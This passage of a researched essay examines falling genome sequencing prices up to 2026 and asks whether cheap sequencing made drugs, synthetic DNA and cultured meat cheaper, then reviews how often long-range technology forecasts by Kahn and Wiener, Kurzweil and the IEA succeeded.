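Illumina's pricing explains only a small part of the gap between the trend and the outcome. The company's gross margin was about 70% in the mid-2010s, so selling at the cost of production would have cut its prices to about a third, while extrapolating the 2008 to 2012 trend missed by a factor of 11,000. The largest single drop after 2012 also came from a new Illumina machine, before any serious competitor had appeared. Competition might still have lowered prices further by giving Illumina more reason to develop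 its next machine quickly.

### Prices in 2026

A serious competitor, Ultima, appeared in 2022. It had raised almost $600 million while keeping its work secret, and it announced a $100 genome, the trade magazine GEN reported. Since October 2026 it has offered a $60 genome (Ultima Genomics (2026)), and in November it won a major sequencing award in Singapore's national precision medicine programme (Ultima Genomics).

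| Offer | Advertised price per genome |
|---|---|
| Illumina, NovaSeq X | about $200 |
| Element Biosciences, Vitari, announced for the second half of 2026 | $100 |
| Ultima, February 2025 | $80 |
| Ultima, October 2026 | $60 |

Illumina sold a genome's worth of sequencing for about $1,000 in 2015. The drop from that price to $60 implies a halving time of just under three years, close to the 32 months in NHGRI's data from 2012 to 2022. New competition has so far kept this slower trend going, with no sign of a return to the pace of 2008.

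These are list prices, and they are not comparable with NHGRI's costs. Ultima's $80, for example, covers only the reading of about 330 million fragments, at 24 cents per million. The laboratory pays separately for staff, sample preparation and the machine, all of which NHGRI's $525 includes. Ultima Genomics' *Solaris 2.0 Max* describes preparation as a separate step that uses adapters from Ultima and kits from other companies.

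The sequencing machine can cost as much per genome as the chemicals. Element's Vitari will sell for $689,000 and could read up to about 5,500 genomes a year, according to Baker's *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*. Spreading that price over three years, as NHGRI does, adds about $42 per genome if the machine runs all the time and about $125 if it runs a third of the time. A Dutch study put the capital cost of an earlier Illumina system at $190 per genome, according to ADLM's *Sequencing the Entire Genome for Less Than $1000*.

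Larger machines make this problem worse for small laboratories. Carlson reports in Synthesis (2025) that one of Ultima's earlier machines can read more than 30,000 genomes a year. The company says its newest model, with the latest wafers, can read more than 60,000 (Ultima Genomics). Only national programmes and very large companies have that many samples, so the lowest prices are available mainly to them.

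The cheap genomes may also differ in quality. Illumina (2025) says that Ultima measured its accuracy on a selection that left out 4.2% of the genome, and that Illumina's own machines made far fewer errors on the full standard test. Illumina ran this comparison itself, before Ultima's 2026 chemistry, so it does not establish whose sequencing is better. But a price per genome means little unless the buyer knows how much of the genome it covers and how accurately.

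Consumers pay much more than any of these list prices. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026), an American health company, began selling medical-quality genome sequences to anyone for $599 each, ten times Ultima's latest price. The price also covers collecting and preparing each person's sample, meeting clinical standards and the company's profit, and denser wafers do little to reduce these.

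## Did cheap sequencing make medicines, synthetic DNA and cultured food cheap?

Cheap sequencing did not make new medicines cheap to develop, and it has barely lowered the cost of growing meat in tanks. Synthesizing DNA got much cheaper, but its cost fell far less than that of sequencing. Most of the cost in all three fields comes from steps other than sequencing, so even an enormous fall in the price of sequencing could save little directly.

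### How much a cheap step can save

Suppose one step makes up a share s of a product's total cost, and that step becomes k times cheaper while everything else stays the same. Then

new total cost / old total cost = 1 − s + s/k

Cheaper sequencing can cut a project's total cost by at most the share spent on sequencing. If that share is 2%, a 180,000-fold fall in the price of sequencing cuts the total by just under 2%. Amdahl's law for computers has the same form.

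Making one step cheaper can save more than that step's share of the total cost if it also makes the other steps work better. If a genetic test leads a drug company to drop a bad drug before a $100 million trial, the company saves the cost of the trial as well as whatever cheaper sequencing saved on the test. Whether cheap sequencing made a product cheaper therefore depends on sequencing's share of the product's cost and on whether it improved the other steps.

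### Eroom's law

Developing a new drug has become far more expensive. Jack Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that a billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, yielded about 100 times as many new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1950 as in 2010. The yield halved about every nine years. Scannell, then a drug industry analyst, and his colleagues named the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) in 2012. The number of approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug kept rising.

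The tools of drug research improved greatly over the same decades. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) gives several examples. The number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The labour needed to work out a protein's structure by X-ray fell to a thousandth of what it had been, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell to a tenth.

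The measure behind Eroom's law is crude. It counts a vaccine that billions of people take the same as a drug that barely helps a few thousand, and the FDA now asks for much more evidence than it did in 1950. But the industry's financial returns on research have fallen too, so the decline in research productivity is probably real.

Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* summarises the four causes that Scannell and colleagues gave in 2012. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of effective existing drugs. Regulators have demanded more evidence since the thalidomide disaster. Companies responded to problems by adding money and staff. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of success in people.

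Because of the first cause, Eroom's law is partly a result of success. When a drug's patent expires, other companies sell copies, called generics, often at about a tenth of the price. Generics filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now fill over 90%. Most of the medicines Americans take did become cheap, because their patents expired. The cheap copies also push companies towards diseases that still lack good treatments, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

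### Why testing more compounds did not help

Before a company tries a drug in people, it tests many candidates in cells, animals or computer models and keeps the best. About 90% of the projects that reach human trials fail, although nearly all of them presumably worked in mice and cell cultures. Scannell and Bosley define a test's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of candidates matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

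A simplified version of Scannell and Bosley's model shows how much the correlation between candidates' test scores and their real effects in patients matters. Suppose that both follow bell curves, and that a company tests 1,000 compounds and takes the one with the best score. If the correlation is 0.5, that compound's expected effect in patients is 1.6 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.4, the company has to test about 23,000 compounds to do as well. In the full model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can likewise offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

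They suspect that predictive validity has fallen over time because good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so companies have little reason to look for more. The tests still in use are mostly for diseases where they predict badly. Companies also have little reason to invent better ones, because once a trial shows that a new approach works, competitors can copy it without having paid for the test. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials because of results from laboratory models that, Scannell writes, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

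Scannell illustrates the older method with the search for drugs against stomach acid in the early 1970s. Chemists working with the pharmacologist James Black optimised some of their compounds in live animals, where they could measure acid, drug levels and side effects at the same time. They tested very few compounds, slowly and at high cost, but learned a lot from each. Companies later screened huge numbers of compounds against a single protein, and in the early years of this screening the strongest binders often had other faults that chemists could not fix.

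This explanation fits the history but is hard to test. The model shows that a small fall in predictive validity would have been enough to cancel the gains from better tools, but not that such a fall happened. Scannell and Bosley concede that many drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 in validity as small or unknowable.

### Has the decline ended?

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. FDA approvals have roughly doubled since then, and Scannell now describes the number of drugs per billion dollars as flat. Cheap sequencing is part of the reason. It lets companies find patients whose disease comes from a known genetic fault, and for such diseases researchers can often build tests that predict well which drugs will work. But many of these diseases are rare, so the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Modern genetics has done much less for common diseases with many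 causes.

*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) covers the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It finds that research efficiency has stabilised but concludes that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive", mainly because so many drugs still fail late in testing. It estimates that a new drug costs over $3.5 billion.

Financial returns look better than that, at least at first. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* tracks the expected yearly return on the late-stage drugs of the largest companies:

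| Year | Expected return on research |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% |
| 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 7.0% |
| 2025, without GLP-1 drugs | 2.9% |

GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for diabetes and obesity, account for more than half of the 2025 return, so most of the recovery depends on one very profitable class of drug. The series also measures expected profit, which rises when companies can charge more or sell to more patients, even if finding a drug costs as much as before. The cost per late-stage drug has risen from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The 2022 low was partly an artefact, because COVID-19 products left the calculation once regulators approved them. Neither the 2024 study nor Deloitte's figures show drug development getting cheaper.

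### Drugs found with AI

Companies now use AI to choose which protein a drug should act on and to design the molecule. No drug found this way had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought for $4 billion. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. BioSpace reports that about 30% of patients in two late-stage studies ended up with completely clear skin. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether AI found it.

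AI had a larger part in rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used its software to choose the target protein and help design the molecule. In an early trial, patients on 60 milligrams a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). In September the company gave the drug to the first patient in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Phase 3 trials are the large, final trials that regulators rely on.

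*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes an ordinary trial, which will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each at about 50 sites. The company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, see first results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI had cut the time needed to develop a drug candidate from scratch to between 9 and 18 months, but that after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

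The bottleneck formula applies to time as well as money. Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so the project should take almost 11 years. Even if producing the candidate took 18 months and AI could have done it instantly, the project would have been only about 14% shorter.

AI might still make drugs cheaper by raising their chance of success. AIAIAI.FYI cites FDA figures for the share of drugs that pass each stage:

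| Stage | Main question | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | about 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | about 33% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large group, and is it safe? | 25% to 30% |

About 6% of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. AI-found drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cautions that few have reached trials and that the advantage may not last. If every drug passed Phase 1 and the later odds stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to about 9%. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate instead would raise it to about 13%. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether a drug works against the disease, so poor predictive validity does the most damage there.

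So far there is little sign that AI has improved drug development. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites a review in a leading journal that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI-derived drugs meet the same Phase 2 bottleneck as others. Primack and Rychlewski blame the cell data used to train the models, which is often too sparse or too messy. Scannell argues that AI trained on data from bad laboratory models only produces "wrong answers" faster. He is more hopeful about companies that start from human data, because he thinks the best combination is good tests and large numbers.

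If AI produces many more drug candidates without improving their odds of success, somebody has to pay for many more trials. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares this to seven lanes of traffic feeding one toll booth, where a fast car gets through no sooner than a slow one. Very few AI-found drugs have completed Phase 3, so the evidence on their odds is still thin, and a few good results would change it quickly.

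### Why writing DNA stayed dearer than reading it

Rob Carlson, who collected the early figures on sequencing, also recorded the cost of making DNA to order, which biologists need to give cells new instructions. Laboratories make short single strands, called oligos, then join them into whole genes. The table converts Carlson's per-base prices into prices per 1,000 bases, roughly the length of a gene for a medium-sized protein.

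| Year | Reading 1,000 bases | Short strands, 1,000 bases in total | A finished gene of 1,000 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $50 | $150 | $4,000 |
| 2006 | 75 cents | $100 | $1,000 |
| 2009 | 0.8 cents | $80 | $390 |
| 2014 | 0.16 cents | $60 | $150 |
| 2017 | – | $50 | $20 |

Between 2003 and 2014, reading DNA became about 31,000 times cheaper, while synthetic genes became 27 times cheaper and short synthetic strands only 2.5 times. Carlson's price for reading DNA then falls a thousandfold in a single year, which does not fit NHGRI's records, so the table omits his 2017 figure for reading. Synthetic genes were still a success by most standards, as their price halved about every 22 months between 2003 and 2017, slightly faster than Moore's law.

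Chemistry explains much of the gap. The standard method builds a strand one base at a time, washing in fresh chemicals for each addition, and a small fraction of the strands miss each step. If 99.5% succeed every time, the share that reach full length after n bases is about

0.995ⁿ

which is 37% for 200 bases but under 1% for 1,000. Manufacturers therefore make strands of up to a few hundred bases, join them and look for a copy without mistakes. Sequencing machines also lose accuracy as they read along a strand, but they can work with short fragments and read each position 30 times, so that errors cancel out. A writer cannot average several faulty genes into a correct one.

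The second difference is in how many different molecules share each wash of chemicals. Sequencing machines read millions of fragments on one surface, while older machines for writing DNA made each strand in its own small column, in much larger amounts than a gene needs. Newer writing machines make many different strands on one chip, each in a tiny volume. Carlson reports in Synthesis that strands from these chips cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 a base, though good data are hard to get. At those prices, the strands for 1,000 bases cost 1 cent to $1, while a finished gene of that length cost $20 in 2017. On those figures, even free strands would make the gene at most about 5% cheaper, because the rest of the price pays for joining, checking and correcting.

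Carlson puts more weight on the market. Each new generation of chips needed more transistors, so there were buyers for cheaper transistors. A company that makes a protein in microbes needs, in principle, only one copy of the gene, because the cells copy it. Demand for synthetic DNA grew only about as fast as its price fell, so the industry's total sales hardly rose in ten years. Many suppliers went bankrupt, often after selling below cost, and Carlson expects that prices may sometimes rise. He thinks storing computer data in DNA could increase demand, since customers would pay for every base.

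The price of a gene is also a tiny part of what a medicine costs. Testing 10,000 different genes of 1,000 bases each would have required $40 million worth of genes in 2003 and $200,000 worth in 2017. The saving is about 1.5% of the $2.67 billion that Deloitte gives for a late-stage drug.

### Protein from tanks

*Rethinking Food and Agriculture*, a 2019 report by Catherine Tubb and Tony Seba for RethinkX, a think tank Seba co-founded, predicted that proteins made in tanks would be five times cheaper than animal proteins by 2030 and ten times cheaper by 2035. It also predicted that the number of cows in the United States would fall by half by 2030. Its main evidence was the falling cost of precision fermentation, in which engineered microbes make one chosen protein, such as the whey protein in milk. According to the report, that cost had fallen from $1 million per kilogram in 2000 to about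 $100 in 2019, and would be below $10 by 2025.

A 10,000-fold fall in 19 years is a halving every 17 months, which is faster than Moore's law. The fall probably reflects a change in the product as well as better methods, because a pure protein made by the gram for medical use costs far more than a bulk food ingredient. The trend is also heading towards a minimum cost, because microbes need sugar. If a kilogram of protein takes 5 kilograms of sugar at 40 cents per kilogram, the sugar alone costs $2, before the cost of the tank, the electricity and separating the protein from the broth.

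Fermentation works well for proteins that people use in tiny amounts. Since 1990, cheese makers have curdled milk with an enzyme from engineered microbes, and a little of the enzyme makes a lot of cheese. But protein that people eat as food has to compete with milk and soy on price per kilogram.

Cultured meat is harder to make, because the product is the animal cells themselves. David Humbird, an American chemical engineer, estimated its cost in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021) by designing a hypothetical large factory. The cells alone would cost about $37 per kilogram in the simpler process and $51 in one that continuously replaces the fluid around them. American shoppers were then paying $9 to $10 for a kilogram of ground beef.

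Animal cells divide only about once a day, poison themselves with their own waste, and lack the tough cell wall that protects microbes from vigorous stirring and bubbling. Humbird therefore limited the tanks to about 20 cubic metres, while microbes grow in tanks of several hundred. Ten tanks of 20 cubic metres need about twice as much tank wall as one of 200, so cultured meat gets little of the saving that makes large chemical plants cheap.

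The tanks also have to stay sterile for days. A single bacterium that doubles every 20 minutes could become a billion in ten hours, and the animal cells have no immune system to stop it, so the factory needs sealed equipment and clean rooms more like those in a drug plant than in a brewery.

Feed is the third cost. Microbes can make protein from sugar and a cheap source of nitrogen, but animal cells need ready-made amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and small amounts of expensive proteins that trigger growth. Humbird concluded that cultured meat would need both more efficient cells and cheap amino acids from plants to displace ordinary meat, and that even these together would not be enough.

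The Dutch consultancy CE Delft was more optimistic. Working with the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternative proteins, it estimated in 2021 that cultured meat could cost about $6.40 per kilogram by 2030. It reached that figure by assuming much cheaper ingredients, denser cultures and investors who would wait far longer for their money. The two studies differ mainly over which of those assumptions engineers and financiers can meet, and cheaper sequencing affects hardly any of them. Sequencing can help a company choose a better line of cells, but it doesn't make sterile steel tanks cheaper.

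So far the market has developed more as Humbird expected. The United States allowed two companies to sell cultured chicken in 2023, and they sold small amounts, mostly through restaurants. Several American states then banned cultured meat, but those bans are a political obstacle and not evidence about cost. Believer Meats built a factory in North Carolina to make about 12,000 tonnes a year, received permission to sell, and closed in December 2025.

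The American cattle herd shrank from about 95 million in 2019 to about 86 million at the start of 2026, its smallest size since 1951. But drought and high costs had led ranchers to sell animals, and beef prices were at record highs, whereas competition from cheap protein would have lowered them. RethinkX expected dairy farming to suffer first, yet the country had slightly more dairy cows in 2025 than in 2019. For RethinkX's forecast to come true, the herd would have to shrink by almost 40 million more animals by 2030.

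## How often do such forecasts fail?

Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of forecasts that extend computing's trends into other fields, so the failure rate is unknown. Some existing records count how many predicted inventions appeared, some check whether events happened near the predicted year, and others track the forecasts of one famous forecaster or one energy agency. Together they suggest that more than half of long-range technology forecasts fail and that forecasts about computing do better than the rest. Forecasters predict too little change as well as too much, and some of the largest errors came from people who assumed that fast growth was about to stop.

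### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 the American nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) checked the list after the century ended, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts with backgrounds in industry and universities independently rated each forecast. Ratings ranged from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes.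 The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* sorts the forecasts into nine groups, including health, materials, aerospace, and biotechnology and agriculture. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other group did better than 50%. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could work out what cheaper equipment would make possible.

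This is decent evidence that computing was easier to forecast than other fields. It is weaker evidence about what happens when forecasters extend computing's trend to other fields, because Kahn and Wiener mostly listed inventions and did not apply the growth rate of chips elsewhere. The groups are also small, at about eleven forecasts each, so one changed verdict in an average group moves its score by about nine percentage points. Some of the computing forecasts were fairly safe, since many companies already used computers in 1967, whereas nobody had put a person into hibernation for months.

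Muehlhauser notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation on the list was, so we can't tell whether 45% is a good score. Many of the forecasts were also ambiguous, and Kahn and Wiener wrote elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

They expressed a lot of confidence in the list, though. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these opinions. If they meant that 90% to 95% of the items would arrive, they were about twice as confident as they should have been. They may have meant only that most items had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each, which would make the error smaller. Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the book also gives even odds, "give or take a factor of five",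 to a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. The upper end of that range is five to one, or 83%, so the items on the main list should have been more likely than that.

The 45% does not depend much on who graded the list. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, graded the same list and judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000. He considered another 25% close, so a generous grader could have reported about three-quarters.

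### Forecasts from sixteen documents

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is a broader study that covers forecasts about population, the economy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins carried it out for Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker where Muehlhauser worked. The forecasts came from sixteen documents dating from 1964 to 2000, including *Limits to Growth*, *The Year 2000*, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and could check 435 of them.

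A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Mullins estimated that someone picking dates at random would succeed 21% of the time.

| Field | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
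|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

(The successes by field add up to 147, five fewer than the study's overall total.)

Energy forecasts did slightly worse than technology forecasts, but there were only 32 of them, so chance could easily explain the gap. Only economic forecasts differed clearly from those in other fields. The study groups all technology together, so it can't test Albright's finding that computing was easier to predict.

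Both studies include *The Year 2000*. By Mullins's rule, 12 of its 32 verified forecasts (38%) succeeded, somewhat below Albright's 45%. One reason may be that Mullins also counted forecasts that came true too early as failures, while Albright's judges only asked whether the innovation had arrived.

Forecasts based on numerical trends did best among the common methods, with 38 successes out of 80, while expert opinion had 10 out of 61. The difference may reflect the subjects and the people involved more than the method. All the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and nearly all the trend forecasts came from three documents. These included a NASA study whose forecasts succeeded 68% of the time and a United Nations projection of urban and rural population, which changes slowly. All the trend forecasts also extended a quantity's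 own past, so their success rate isn't evidence for borrowing a trend from another field.

Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. That holds for the 236 predicted events that had happened by the time of the study. The analysis could not assign an error in years to the other 187 forecasts, many of which described things that had not happened. If we include those, forecasts are probably more often too early than too late.

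### Grading Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than almost any other advocate of exponential trends, and people have graded them many times. The results differ enormously:

| Who graded | Predictions | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | same list | 30% |
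| A strict reading of a Wikipedia list | 59 | 7% |

The first four rows cover the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives Kurzweil's first count, which combines 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct" predictions. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, revised these figures to 115 and 12 out of 147 predictions, with 17 partly correct and three wrong. The volunteers' figures come from *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and include predictions that they judged only weakly true. The last row uses a different list, drawn from several of his books, and counts only predictions that came true as written.

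Much of the wording is loose, which partly explains the gap. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marks this correct because people clipped music players to their blouses and wore hearing aids with chips inside. A grader who thinks of a personal computer as something with a screen and a keyboard will mark the prediction wrong. Kurzweil also treats a technology as common when it is on sale, while many other graders require most people to be using it.

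Kurzweil and some of his graders also disagree about dates. He made his predictions by decade, so he counts those that were only a few years from coming true as essentially correct, but graders who hold him to 2009 do not.

Graders also divide the text differently, and have counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions in the same book. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true. Counting the halves separately turns a failed prediction into a score of 50%, although the half that came true required no change. Many predictions about computer speed also succeed or fail together, so someone who is right about the trend can score dozens of points for one insight.

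Kurzweil complains that critics pick out his failures, and mentions one who listed three correct predictions and five false ones and ignored the rest. That is a fair objection to reviews of a few examples, but the volunteers worked from the full list. His own grading is prone to the opposite bias, since people tend to interpret their own vague predictions generously. Hines reports that he and his colleagues, as well as Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, graded their own forecasts at about 67% correct, a score outsiders rarely give futurists.

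None of these percentages measures how often Kurzweil was right when he extended a trend from computing into another field. In one such prediction, which The New Atlantis quotes from the 1999 book, Kurzweil expected that by 2009 falling prices would have spread beyond computers, because better computing would affect nearly every part of the economy. But American consumer prices were about 29% higher in 2009 than in 1999. They dipped slightly in 2009, during a recession and after oil had become much cheaper, so a grader who ignored the stated cause could mark the prediction correct.

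Kurzweil's theory is also hard to test because it is unclear which technologies it covers. In 2010 he wrote that it applied only to information technologies, and that men's razors "are not (yet) an information technology". The "yet" allows him to add a technology once it starts improving quickly. Technologies added this way can't prove the theory wrong, so a fair test would require him to name them in advance, as he did with solar power.

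### Solar forecasts that were too low

People have also underestimated many technologies. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes most technology forecasts as too optimistic, but lists mobile phones, computers, cars and railways as exceptions that surprised even some of their inventors and promoters. Solar power is the best-documented recent case.

In the baseline scenario of the 2018 *World Energy Outlook*, published by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, yearly solar installations declined steadily to about 90 gigawatts in 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The world installed 605 gigawatts in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026), nearly seven times the scenario's figure for 2035.

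The 2015 edition made a similar mistake. It projected that annual installations of all renewables would level off at 144 gigawatts until 2040, but they reached about 800 in 2025. pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015) reports that the Energy Watch Group, a German-led organisation, also complained that solar developers had already reached the costs the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040.

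pv magazine also describes a study of every edition from 1993 to 2022. The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but it had underestimated the growth of renewable electricity, and especially of solar power, throughout. Total demand grows slowly, so assuming that next year will look much like this year works well. The same assumption fails badly for something that doubles every two or three years.

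The IEA says that its scenarios are not forecasts. The baseline describes what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already announced, but governments kept adding new ones. This excuses part of the error, but it doesn't excuse using cost assumptions that were already ten years out of date when published.

Extending the growth trend would have produced the opposite error. Farmer and Lafond calculated in 2015 that solar energy, which had grown 42.5% a year for three decades, would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027 if it continued at that pace. That implies about 10% in 2025, roughly two and a half times the actual share. Solar supplied roughly 4% that year, counted as they counted it, by the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. Farmer and Lafond offered the extrapolation only as an illustration, and warned that production seems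 more likely than cost to drift away from an exponential trend.

In 2015, the IEA's high-renewables scenario had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Their share passed 8% in 2025. The best forecast in 2015 would have had solar growing much faster than in the IEA's scenario but more slowly than in the past. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) assumed that cumulative production of solar panels would keep growing 32% a year on a logarithmic scale until 2025, but noted that most expert studies expected a slowdown. Solar output grew about 24% a year on that scale between 2015 and 2025.

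The IEA's newer projections still have annual solar installations staying roughly level. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports a forecast of 3.6 terawatts between 2025 and 2030, or about 600 gigawatts a year, with a slight dip from 2026 to 2028 because of slowdowns in China and the United States. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives an average of 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, depending on the scenario. *Beyond 2050* (2025) suggests that even the IEA's net-zero emissions scenario may be conservative about solar, because the agency has underestimated it so often. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but there are stronger reasons to expect growth to slow now than there were in 2015. Some grids already have more solar power at noon than they can easily use, and a forecaster who only corrects for the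 IEA's past mistakes would miss that.

### Forecasts of cost

Experts have underestimated falls in cost too. In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared experts' forecasts from earlier surveys with forecasts they made themselves by applying Moore's law and Wright's law to past data. They checked both against actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The formulas were more accurate overall, though the experts gave narrower ranges. Almost all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government support and growing markets sped it up. The study is the closest thing to a fair comparison of experts and trend lines in energy, but six technologies is a small sample, and researchers are more likely to survey experts about technologies that governments are already backing.

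Climate models may still be overestimating the future cost of solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts for solar and wind with the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected for its sixth assessment report. For the same amount of solar and wind capacity in 2040, 85% of the scenarios had solar costing more than the researchers' central forecast, while the wind costs agreed fairly well. They explain the gap for solar by noting that its future cost depends heavily on its current cost, so scenarios that start from old prices soon go out of date. Both sets of figures are forecasts, so we don't yet know which is right about 2040.

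Experts erred in the opposite direction on American nuclear power, where for decades their cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. The US Congressional Budget Office also found that 75 reactors on which construction began between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates, excluding interest.

The nuclear forecasts were too optimistic year after year, and the IEA's solar scenarios were too cautious. Forecasters can't remove random errors, but they can correct a repeated one by comparing old forecasts with outcomes and adjusting the next forecast. In both cases the experts could see the outcomes but mostly kept making the same mistake. The nuclear industry had a commercial reason to be optimistic, and the IEA, which advises governments, probably thought caution was the responsible choice.

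### Scoring the cases

The table below scores eleven forecasts on shape, rate, date and quantity. A forecast passes on shape if the quantity followed the kind of curve the forecaster expected, such as an exponential fall. It passes on rate if the actual yearly rate was between two-thirds and one and a half times the forecast rate. It passes on date if the predicted level arrived, or is on course to arrive, early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast period, which is Mullins's window. It passes on quantity if its conclusion was about the same quantity as the trend. Words in brackets describe what happened.

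| Forecast | Shape | Rate | Date | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965: 65,000 components per chip by 1975 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost estimates for American reactors, 1960s and 1970s | No (costs rose) | No | No | Yes |
| Cleantech investors, 2006–2011: solar gets cheaper, so solar start-ups will profit | Yes | None given | None given | No |
| Kurzweil, 2008: solar doubles every two years and meets all energy needs by 2028 | Yes | Yes | No (late) | No |
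| Kramer and Haigh, 2009: new energy technologies grow 26% a year | Yes | Yes | None given | Yes |
| Nagy and colleagues, data to 2009: home solar power costs 6 cents in 2020 | Yes | Unclear | No (late) | Yes |
| Kurzweil, 2011: medicine a million times more powerful for the same cost by 2031 | No | No | No | No |
| Farmer and Lafond, data to 2013: solar panels get 10% cheaper a year | Yes | No (faster) | No (early) | Yes |
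| IEA, 2018: yearly solar installations decline to 2035 | No (they grew) | No | No | Yes |
| RethinkX, 2019: cheap protein from tanks halves American cow numbers by 2030 | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Sequencing costs of 2008–2012, extended to 2019 | Yes | No (slower) | No (late) | Yes |

Seven of the eleven forecasts were right about the shape of the trend, but only Moore's was also right about the date. Costs and output often follow exponential trends, but forecasters still get the timing wrong because a small error in the rate compounds. Several of the date errors would have done little harm, though. For example, someone who relied on Farmer and Lafond's forecast would have found solar panels cheaper than expected, and Farmer and Lafond had estimated a typical error of about a factor of two.

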